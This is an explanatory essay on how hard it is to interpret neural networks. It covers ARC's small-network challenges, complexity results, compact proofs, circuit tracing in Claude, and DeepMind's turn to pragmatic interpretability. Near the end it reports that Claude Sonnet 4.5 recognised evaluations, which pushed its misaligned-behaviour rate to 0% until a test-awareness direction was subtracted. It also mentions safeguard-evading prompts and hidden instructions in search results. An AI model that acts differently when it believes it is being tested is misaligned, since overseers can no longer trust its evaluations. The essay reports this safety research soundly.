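The researchers understood enough to build a more accurate network by hand. They extended the idea behind neurons 1, 6 and 7 to all ten positions, so that their network calculates the maximum with each number left out in turn. It has 22 hidden neurons, is right 99% of the time, and makes about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained network. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

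For this task, people found it easier to invent a solution than to understand the one that training found. Inventing one is even easier if it doesn't have to be a neural network, since one line of Python, `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])`, finds the position of the second-largest number in a list `x` of distinct numbers.

The comparison between the two networks is uneven, because the hand-built one has 22 hidden neurons and room for 726 parameters, while training had to fit its solution into 432. ARC doesn't report a hand-built network with 16 neurons that does as well as the trained one. The researchers also had help from the trained network, where they found the idea of leaving out one number. This is a small example of what Olah hoped people would do with microscope AI, which is to learn a useful method from a network and apply it themselves. They didn't need to explain the other 11 neurons to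 do it.

The network was also much easier to train than to explain. Training 432 parameters is a small job for an ordinary computer, but several people had put substantial effort into the analysis without finishing it.

### Is the standard too strict?

Many interpretability researchers have a less demanding standard than ARC. They would usually accept a description of what each group of neurons does, supported by ablations, as an explanation of the algorithm. Nanda's team used this kind of evidence to present its account of modular addition as complete. By that standard, the 432-parameter network may be much closer to being explained, especially since readers of ARC's post have added to the account.

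One reader described the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation overall, but nearer 95% in some subsets. The reader called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because they had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern and had not looked at ten of the neurons.

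Martin Keane, another reader, found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set every input except the two largest to zero. This suggests that the other eight numbers interfere and cause the mistakes. Almost every ablation he tried reduced accuracy sharply, so the network seems to have few redundant parts. In his description, the hidden values move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the final weights convert the angle into a position. An adjustment about a quarter of the size depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

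Another participant asked Keane whether he could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step for each arrangement of the two largest numbers. Once that is known, the network's steps reduce to linear algebra, with separate calculations for different pairs of positions. He wasn't sure he had followed ARC's brief, and nobody in the discussion confirmed that he had.

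These accounts describe the network's behaviour on simplified inputs better than they explain its mistakes. They would probably satisfy someone who wanted to know roughly how the network works, but they would be less useful to someone who needed to know when it fails, which is why ARC wants explanations. This stricter standard can be met, at least for the smallest network.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us." He doubted that any existing approach to mechanistic interpretability could handle them. When he said that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks, he seems to have meant that it couldn't do so with the general, automatic methods it wants, because its researchers had already explained the ten-parameter network by hand.

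A commenter replied that a tool called ATLAS had solved the 432-parameter network. According to an AI model's summary, the tool calculates the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure that sampling gives. The code was private, so this claim remains unverified. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because even an estimate from a million random samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, and an independent calculation should differ slightly from it. The tool may have sorted the same samples into right and wrong answers, which would not be a mechanistic estimate.

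### The white-box estimation challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd run a public contest on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. Given the weights, an entry has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to use sampling at all.

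In the first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and each entry could use about as much computation as 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give ARC's kind of method a better chance.

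*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's unofficial survey of teams' published methods, reports that calculating averages and variances layer by layer left a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, and that extra computation didn't reduce it. Tracking third-order quantities as well had a 46-fold advantage in networks with 4 layers, but only a 1.3-fold advantage in those with 32, where the method also became unstable. Small errors build up as they carry over from layer to layer.

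The weights were still useful. One of the most accurate published entries used them to identify neurons that were almost always off or almost always on, calculated those directly, and used its samples for the uncertain ones. Four teams independently used mechanistic calculations to guide or correct sampling rather than replace it. The survey doesn't cover the entries at the top of the leaderboard, because those teams had published nothing about their methods.

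The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. A participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but final results don't seem to be public yet. Even a clear win for mechanistic methods would not solve AlgZoo's problem of learned structure.

ARC had also hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimate can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error from n samples is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these errors over n = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always keeps the sum finite. The conjecture would have given researchers a precise test to use in their search, in place of the informal idea of "mechanistic".

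Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) write in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture is very likely false. About six months into their work, after they had found methods that keep the total finite for several problems, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates do as well as sampling, and the researchers lowered their confidence in that principle only slightly.

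The counterexample is itself a solution that came with little explanation. Hilton and colleagues checked it in Lean and understood it well enough to be confident that it exposes a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. They decided presenting it properly wasn't worth the time, and instead published a short summary written by another AI model.

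## What theory says about finding and checking explanations

Researchers have so far failed to explain most of the networks in AlgZoo, but a few failures don't show that no quick method exists. Complexity theorists can sometimes prove this for a whole class of problems. They have studied several of the questions that people ask about trained networks, and many of the results are discouraging. But such a theorem can be true because of a few hard cases, so it may be weak evidence about the networks that developers actually train.

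### Explaining one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an imaginary journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. She might ask for a sufficient reason, a set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever its other features, such as being more than ten pages long in small type. Or she might ask what share of papers with certain features the system accepts.

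The difficulty of these questions depends on the kind of system. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A perceptron adds up weighted features and accepts if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network combines many such sums. In the table, "hard" means that no method can answer the question quickly for every system of that kind, unless P equals NP or a similar widely believed conjecture is false.

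| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Is this proposed reason sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many inputs does the system accept? | Easy | Hard exactly, easy approximately | Hard even approximately |

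It is easy to find the fewest features whose removal would change a perceptron's decision, because the features don't interact. Suppose a perceptron gives three features of a paper the weights 5, 3 and 1, and accepts any paper that scores at least 4. A paper with all three features scores 9. It scores 4 without the heaviest feature and 1 without the two heaviest, so two features must be removed to get it rejected. There is no need to try other combinations, because removing the same number of lighter features would lower the score by less. In a multilayer network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so this shortcut fails.

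Even checking a proposed reason can be hard. If a reason fixes 10 of a paper's 40 yes-or-no features, confirming it may require checking all 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) combinations of the other 30. A single counterexample would refute the reason, but no known form of short proof works for every correct reason. Trained weights, by contrast, are quick to test. Solutions are usually easier to check than to find, but that doesn't help someone looking for this kind of explanation.

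The last row of the table is close to what ARC wants to deduce from a network's parameters, but the result doesn't refute ARC's matching sampling principle. It rules out a quick method that always gets within, say, 10% of the true count, even for a network that accepts one input in a trillion. ARC asks only for estimates as good as those from sampling, which would almost certainly miss such rare inputs.

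Barceló and colleagues don't claim to measure how well people understand these systems. People usually consider both decision trees and perceptrons readable, yet one of the questions is harder to answer for decision trees and another is harder for perceptrons. The results for multilayer networks are more consistent, and they apply even to networks with only a few layers.

### A hard question about a simple network

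These questions are hard for multilayer networks because such networks can carry out any logical calculation. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "x and y".

Suppose someone uses such neurons to build a network that checks colourings of a map. Each country has three inputs, for red, green and blue, and the input for its colour is 1 while the other two are 0. Each border has three neurons, one for each colour, which fire if the countries on both sides have that colour. The network outputs yes if none of these neurons fires.

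Anyone who knows this can describe the network's algorithm in a sentence and predict its answer for any particular colouring. But to find out whether it ever answers yes, they must work out whether three colours are enough for the map. A map of 50 countries has 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, possible colourings, and no known method settles the question quickly for every map. A person can therefore understand a network's algorithm completely and still be unable to answer a simple question about its behaviour.

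Many maps are easy, though. If four countries all border one another, three colours can't be enough, so finding four such countries settles the question. The problem is hard in the worst case because no known quick method works for every map.

### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied searches for the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. A small invented network illustrates these searches. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether they differ. Its four hidden neurons compute the values below, with negative values replaced by 0:

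| x | y | A: x − y | B: y − x | C: x + y | D: x + y − 1 | A + B + C − 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network answers "different" when the total in the last column is at least 1. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still gives the right answers when all the others are set to zero. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six are sufficient. Two of these, A with B and C with D, need both their neurons. Trying all 16 sets is easy, but the network that Nanda's team studied has 512 neurons, which form 2^512 sets, or about 10^154.

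Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, even if the circuit has to work for only one input. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's answer is also hard. These problems remain hard for shallow networks, and no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit close to the smallest size.

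Some searches are easy. A program can find the neurons that respond to every dog picture in a collection and to no others by running all the pictures through the network and checking each neuron. It can also easily find a sufficient circuit for a particular input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks that circuit, if the circuit may contain superfluous neurons.

One way to do this is to remove neurons one at a time until an answer goes wrong. In the small network, a program that checks all four inputs can remove A and then B without harm, but removing C causes a mistake, so it reports C and D as the circuit. If it starts with C, the answers stay correct, but removing A next causes a mistake. It then reports A, B and D, although D isn't needed. This method takes at most one test per neuron, but the circuit it finds depends on the order of removal.

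Conmy and colleagues' automated method for finding circuits also removes components one at a time when doing so barely changes the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because this method runs quickly, it is unlikely to solve the hard version of the problem but well suited to the easier one. They think this helps explain why such tools often return circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. The theorems are consistent with those failures, but flaws in the tools or the tests could also cause them.

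### Worst cases and ordinary training

Training is also hard in the worst case. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights make a network fit a set of examples is NP-complete, even for one with three neurons. Yet gradient descent routinely finds good weights for networks with billions of parameters. So the worst-case hardness of finding circuits can't show that explaining a network takes more work than training it.

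Training has to work only on a set of examples, and fitting them is in NP. It is fairer to compare this with finding a small circuit that matches the network on a known set of inputs, which is also in NP. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is in a class believed to be harder, which suggests that explanations are more demanding when they have to cover every input. People would want such explanations if they had to rule out rare failures.

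No method for finding explanations has a record comparable to that of gradient descent in training networks. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that researchers could translate the NP-complete versions of their circuit problems into the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs for solving that problem often work well in practice despite its worst-case difficulty.

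Trained networks may also have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find than the theorems suggest. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle, but think the evidence so far is against it. Their evidence is the mixed results of existing tools, so it can't show how well a better tool would do.

### Programs that nobody can read

Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that every network can be explained efficiently. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works while keeping its behaviour the same. In the most studied version, indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell which of them a rewritten program came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that this is possible if several well-studied cryptographic assumptions hold.

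A neural network is a program, so the result covers networks too. Suppose one program adds modulo 113 by the Clock method, another uses the Pizza method, and someone pads them to the same size and obfuscates both. Anyone could run the obfuscated programs and see that they add correctly, but no efficient procedure could tell which method each one uses. So if the cryptographic assumptions are right, no efficient procedure can explain every network from its weights alone. A good explanation may still exist, and the person who obfuscated the program may know it. ARC's no-coincidence principle, that very unlikely behaviour always has an explanation, could therefore be true even if nobody could find some of the explanations.

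However, an obfuscator rewrites a finished program to hide how it works, whereas gradient descent isn't designed to make weights hard to read. This is a good reason not to expect ordinary networks to be as unreadable as obfuscated ones, but it doesn't prove that they are readable. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm wasn't designed to hide anything either, yet analysts couldn't work out how its circuit measured time.

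The Alignment Research Center plans to get around obfuscation by recording structure as training creates it. Its researchers think they must watch training to build tools that an adversary can't fool. They see this plan as related to the search for a short description of how a network came about.

The Alignment Research Center uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without training on human games. In principle, a short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed could reproduce every weight in the network. But using this program to predict AlphaZero's moves would require repeating the whole training run first. Progressively longer programs might take less and less time to run. A series of such programs might be a useful form of explanation, although the Center admits that many of its ideas in this area are half-baked.

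It is also unclear how much work it would take to produce such a record. Nanda's team traced the Clock method through training, but only after working out the finished method by hand. ARC's procedure would have to detect new structure without advance information about what the network would learn.

### When several explanations fit

Access to the network also helps less if a wrong explanation can pass the tests. In the four-neuron network, one researcher might report that A and B each detect one of the two ways the inputs can differ. Another might report that C counts the ones and D cancels the count when there are two. These two circuits share no neurons, and each answers correctly on its own. The full network uses both at once, so each researcher has explained only half of it.

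Testing one neuron at a time would make the problem worse. Removing A, B or C alone doesn't change any answer, but removing D makes the network classify two ones as different. A researcher might conclude that D is the only important neuron, even though A and B can do the whole task without it.

Friedman and colleagues found a related problem in trained networks. They simplified transformers that had learned tasks such as matching brackets, for example by grouping similar internal values together. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on inputs resembling the training data but less so on new kinds of input, so testing only familiar inputs would have made the simplifications seem more accurate than they were.

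*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can match a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it gives also closely match the network's own values at each layer. An explanation that mentions only A and B is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it leaves out the values of C and D.

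They also argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. If it is false for some networks, people will never fully understand them. Even where it holds, understanding a network could take far longer than training it did.

### Choosing between explanations

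In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) look for ways to choose between rival explanations. One motivating case is the disagreement over whether networks that compose permutations use matrices or cosets. They first require a valid explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace the causes step by step and make falsifiable predictions.

Among valid explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if its supporters can keep adjusting it to fit whatever they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea as a score:

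score = log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves this score. Suppose adding an exception makes the observed data eight times more probable, which adds 3 bits to the score, but writing the exception down takes 10 bits. The score then falls by 7 bits. ARC's surprise accounting works similarly.

Popular methods meet these criteria unevenly. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features, may find some features that hardly affect what the network does. Researchers could change their explanation of those features and still predict the network's outputs almost as well. Circuit studies identify causes better, but they usually treat each task separately and don't explain how circuits combine or which ones to expect in a new network.

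These criteria can help researchers reject a bad explanation, but they don't make a good one easier to find. Some also conflict, since a simpler explanation is often less accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method called compact proofs, which measures both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi worked on such proofs as a co-author of the study by Wu and colleagues.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

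In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. A computer can try all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The networks learned a simple method. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number with the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. For the list 40, 39, 20 and 10, the 40 therefore gets about 77% of the attention, the 39 gets nearly all the rest, and the network answers 40.

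Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy couldn't be lower than a certain figure. Wherever the explanation left something out, the proof had to assume that the missing part behaved as badly as possible. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof with a high guarantee. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee, and tried 102 strategies. Four of them show the trade-off:

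| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check simpler lists | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also approximate the attention cheaply | 2^21 (2 million) | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The last column estimates how much the proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee but no understanding. It leaves more than a billion numbers, because it treats the score of each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs as a separate fact.

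The second proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on every such list made from a longer list's numbers, it must also be right on the longer list. This reduced the number of operations by a factor of about 4 million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

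The third proof also uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention. Understanding the network raised this proof's guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same number of operations. Some quantities inside the network hardly change from one input to another, so Gross and colleagues could separate out their averages and assume the worst only about the small remaining differences. Guarantees tended to be higher for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely.

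Proofs like these can show that an explanation fits the outputs but misses the mechanism. Wu and colleagues used them to test the matrix and coset accounts. A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, though, because the proof may make poor use of it. The number of operations leaves out the time people spent finding the explanation and devising the proof, so it doesn't measure the full effort of explaining the network.

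The method failed when many small errors had to be combined. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. In the trained networks, Gross and colleagues could approximate the attention calculation as a whole with little error. When they approximated each underlying matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless.

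They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. Without one, a proof either requires the full calculation or gives a much weaker guarantee. The problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers, where errors have more chances to build up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with estimates that are right in typical cases. ARC, which funded the project, is trying to do this with mechanistic estimates. These can treat errors as independent when there is no reason to think otherwise, which avoids the inflated totals but loses the certainty of a proof.

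## What it has taken to interpret large models, and whether AI changes the cost

Gross and colleagues could test their small transformers on every possible input. Nobody can do this for a large language model, which accepts any text, so researchers tracing its mechanisms mostly study one prompt at a time. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed work of this kind. Its first step is to break the model's activations into features, because most individual neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

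### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU is the rectified linear unit's cut-off at zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

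|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the values in f)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any given input.

Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It can give them directions 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value then changes with all three concepts, so it has no clear meaning. An autoencoder can have one feature for each concept, which multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's direction and adds the results. When only B is present, the totals are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the cut-off removes the negative ones, so only the feature for B is active. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the features for A and B each come to 0.5 instead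 of 1. The method works best when few concepts are present at the same time.

Training produces features without labels, so a person or another language model has to read passages in which a feature is active and work out what they have in common.

It is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by testing autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that the features autoencoders find are the ones the model uses.

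### From features to a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace the steps on a particular prompt and show them in a diagram called an attribution graph.

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between words, and usually a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the neurons' output using only a few active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

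Next, the researchers substitute these features for the neurons. In a small 18-layer model, the substituted version chose the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy words and words the original got wrong. This isn't accurate enough to explain individual answers, so for each prompt the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms to make up the difference. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently. The correction terms have no interpretation, so they show what the explanation leaves out.

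With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.6 contributes 1.2 to the next feature. If another feature contributes −0.5, the total is 0.7, and the next feature activates if this exceeds its threshold. In the graph, the features are nodes and the contributions are the lines between them.

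Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines between its nodes. A program removes the nodes and lines that have little influence on the answer. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 out of 1 for completeness, while a version with 55 nodes scored 0.70. People then read the remaining features, label them and group similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but found no automatic method good enough for all the explanations they wanted to give.

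Finally, they test the explanation on the original model by suppressing or activating a group of features and checking whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, with a transcoder of 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

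The graph contains both kinds of route. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features for saying "Austin". The other route is a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they swapped these in for the Texas features on the original prompt, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, because a model that used only the shortcut would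 still have output Austin.

The same model's method for adding 36 and 59 is less like the one children learn at school. Ameisen and colleagues found that one set of features estimates the total at about 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model gave 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it gave 91, not the 92 that 6 and 6 would give, so the explanation isn't exact.

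Addition also showed how easily people mislabel features. The researchers thought, from looking at ordinary text, that one feature meant "the answer ends in 5", but it detected a 6 being added to a 9. They could correct this because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete list of inputs exists for a feature connected with refusing harmful requests, and the model has dozens of these features with slightly different meanings.

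### What it costs to explain one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

If an attempt takes three hours and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours of work. The result is a partial account of how the model produced one answer. A programmer could write a table of states and capitals in less time, though the table wouldn't do anything else that Claude does. The 12 hours also exclude the cost of training the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues call significant. Researchers train it once per model and can then study as many prompts as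 they like.

Many of the failures occurred because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Likewise, when Claude picked 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how the model recognised the right date.

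In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds the signals behind attention from a single run of the model, without training a replacement model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of publicly available models, so other groups don't have to write their own. These steps should make graphs easier to produce, but somebody still has to read them.

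An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the problem worse by splitting general concepts into more specific features, which people had to regroup by hand.

### The words a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, a way to look inside a model that takes fewer resources. It translates the activations at an intermediate layer into a short list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

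A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculated how small changes at a given layer affect the final layer, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

To read the activations h at that layer, they multiply h by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because a slope measured on one prompt would mix what the activations generally mean with how that prompt uses them. Once J is calculated for each layer, it works on any prompt.

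When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its visible answer was just the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or recognised instructions hidden in search results.

These word-like activations also affect the model's reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the concept of France is present in this form, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed all such activations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

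The lens makes part of a large model much easier to read, but most of the processing happens outside that part, and the readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic version also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single word or word fragment. Above all, the lens produces a list of words, which shows what is present but not the steps that connect one item to the next. By the standards set out at the beginning, the lens mostly identifies features, although the tests in which researchers changed those features go somewhat further.

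### Google DeepMind gives up on full explanations

Other researchers had already concluded that effort was better spent on partial understanding. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, about the simplest tool available. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and gives a warning if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

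The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, some of which used unfamiliar tricks to get around a model's safeguards. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

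The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. The autoencoder did help them discover that some of their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods.

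Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Their experiment is a fair test of usefulness, but a probe shows only that the model contains information about harmful intent, not how the model recognises it.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, heads the DeepMind team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team gave up trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on a concrete task.

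The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts to get a direction that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could correct the test this way without knowing how the model recognised it. The paper highlights how well this simple method worked compared with more complex ones.

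Nanda's team gives several reasons for doubting that a near-complete explanation is within reach. Models spread concepts across layers as well as neurons, sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and networks can compensate for ablations. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining how a model chooses one word covers very little of what it does. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued for a similar change of direction earlier in 2025.

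### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that reports of the original programme's death were "greatly exaggerated." He thinks researchers have been finding simpler circuits and testing more rigorously whether these match what the network does. He also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

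One reader of the DeepMind post raised a different objection, that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. The reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before they had them. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability methods have overhead that black-box methods don't. If researchers judge both only by their results on a task, they may not keep the methods that produce understanding. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents understandable frontier systems as an achievable engineering goal, but Goodfire is an interpretability company and has a stake in that being true.

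The two camps mostly disagree about where an extra researcher would be most useful. The DeepMind team's disappointment is evidence that fully explaining a large model takes more labour than the field has put into it so far. Neither that disappointment nor Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism settles whether explaining a model takes more resources than training it.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

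The circuits in Claude mostly explain how it does things that people can already do. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues instead tried to teach people something that only a network had learned, which is the purpose of microscope AI. They used AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that separated positions along the best continuation from positions along worse ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They removed candidates that human games already seemed to contain. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this version chose better moves in other positions.

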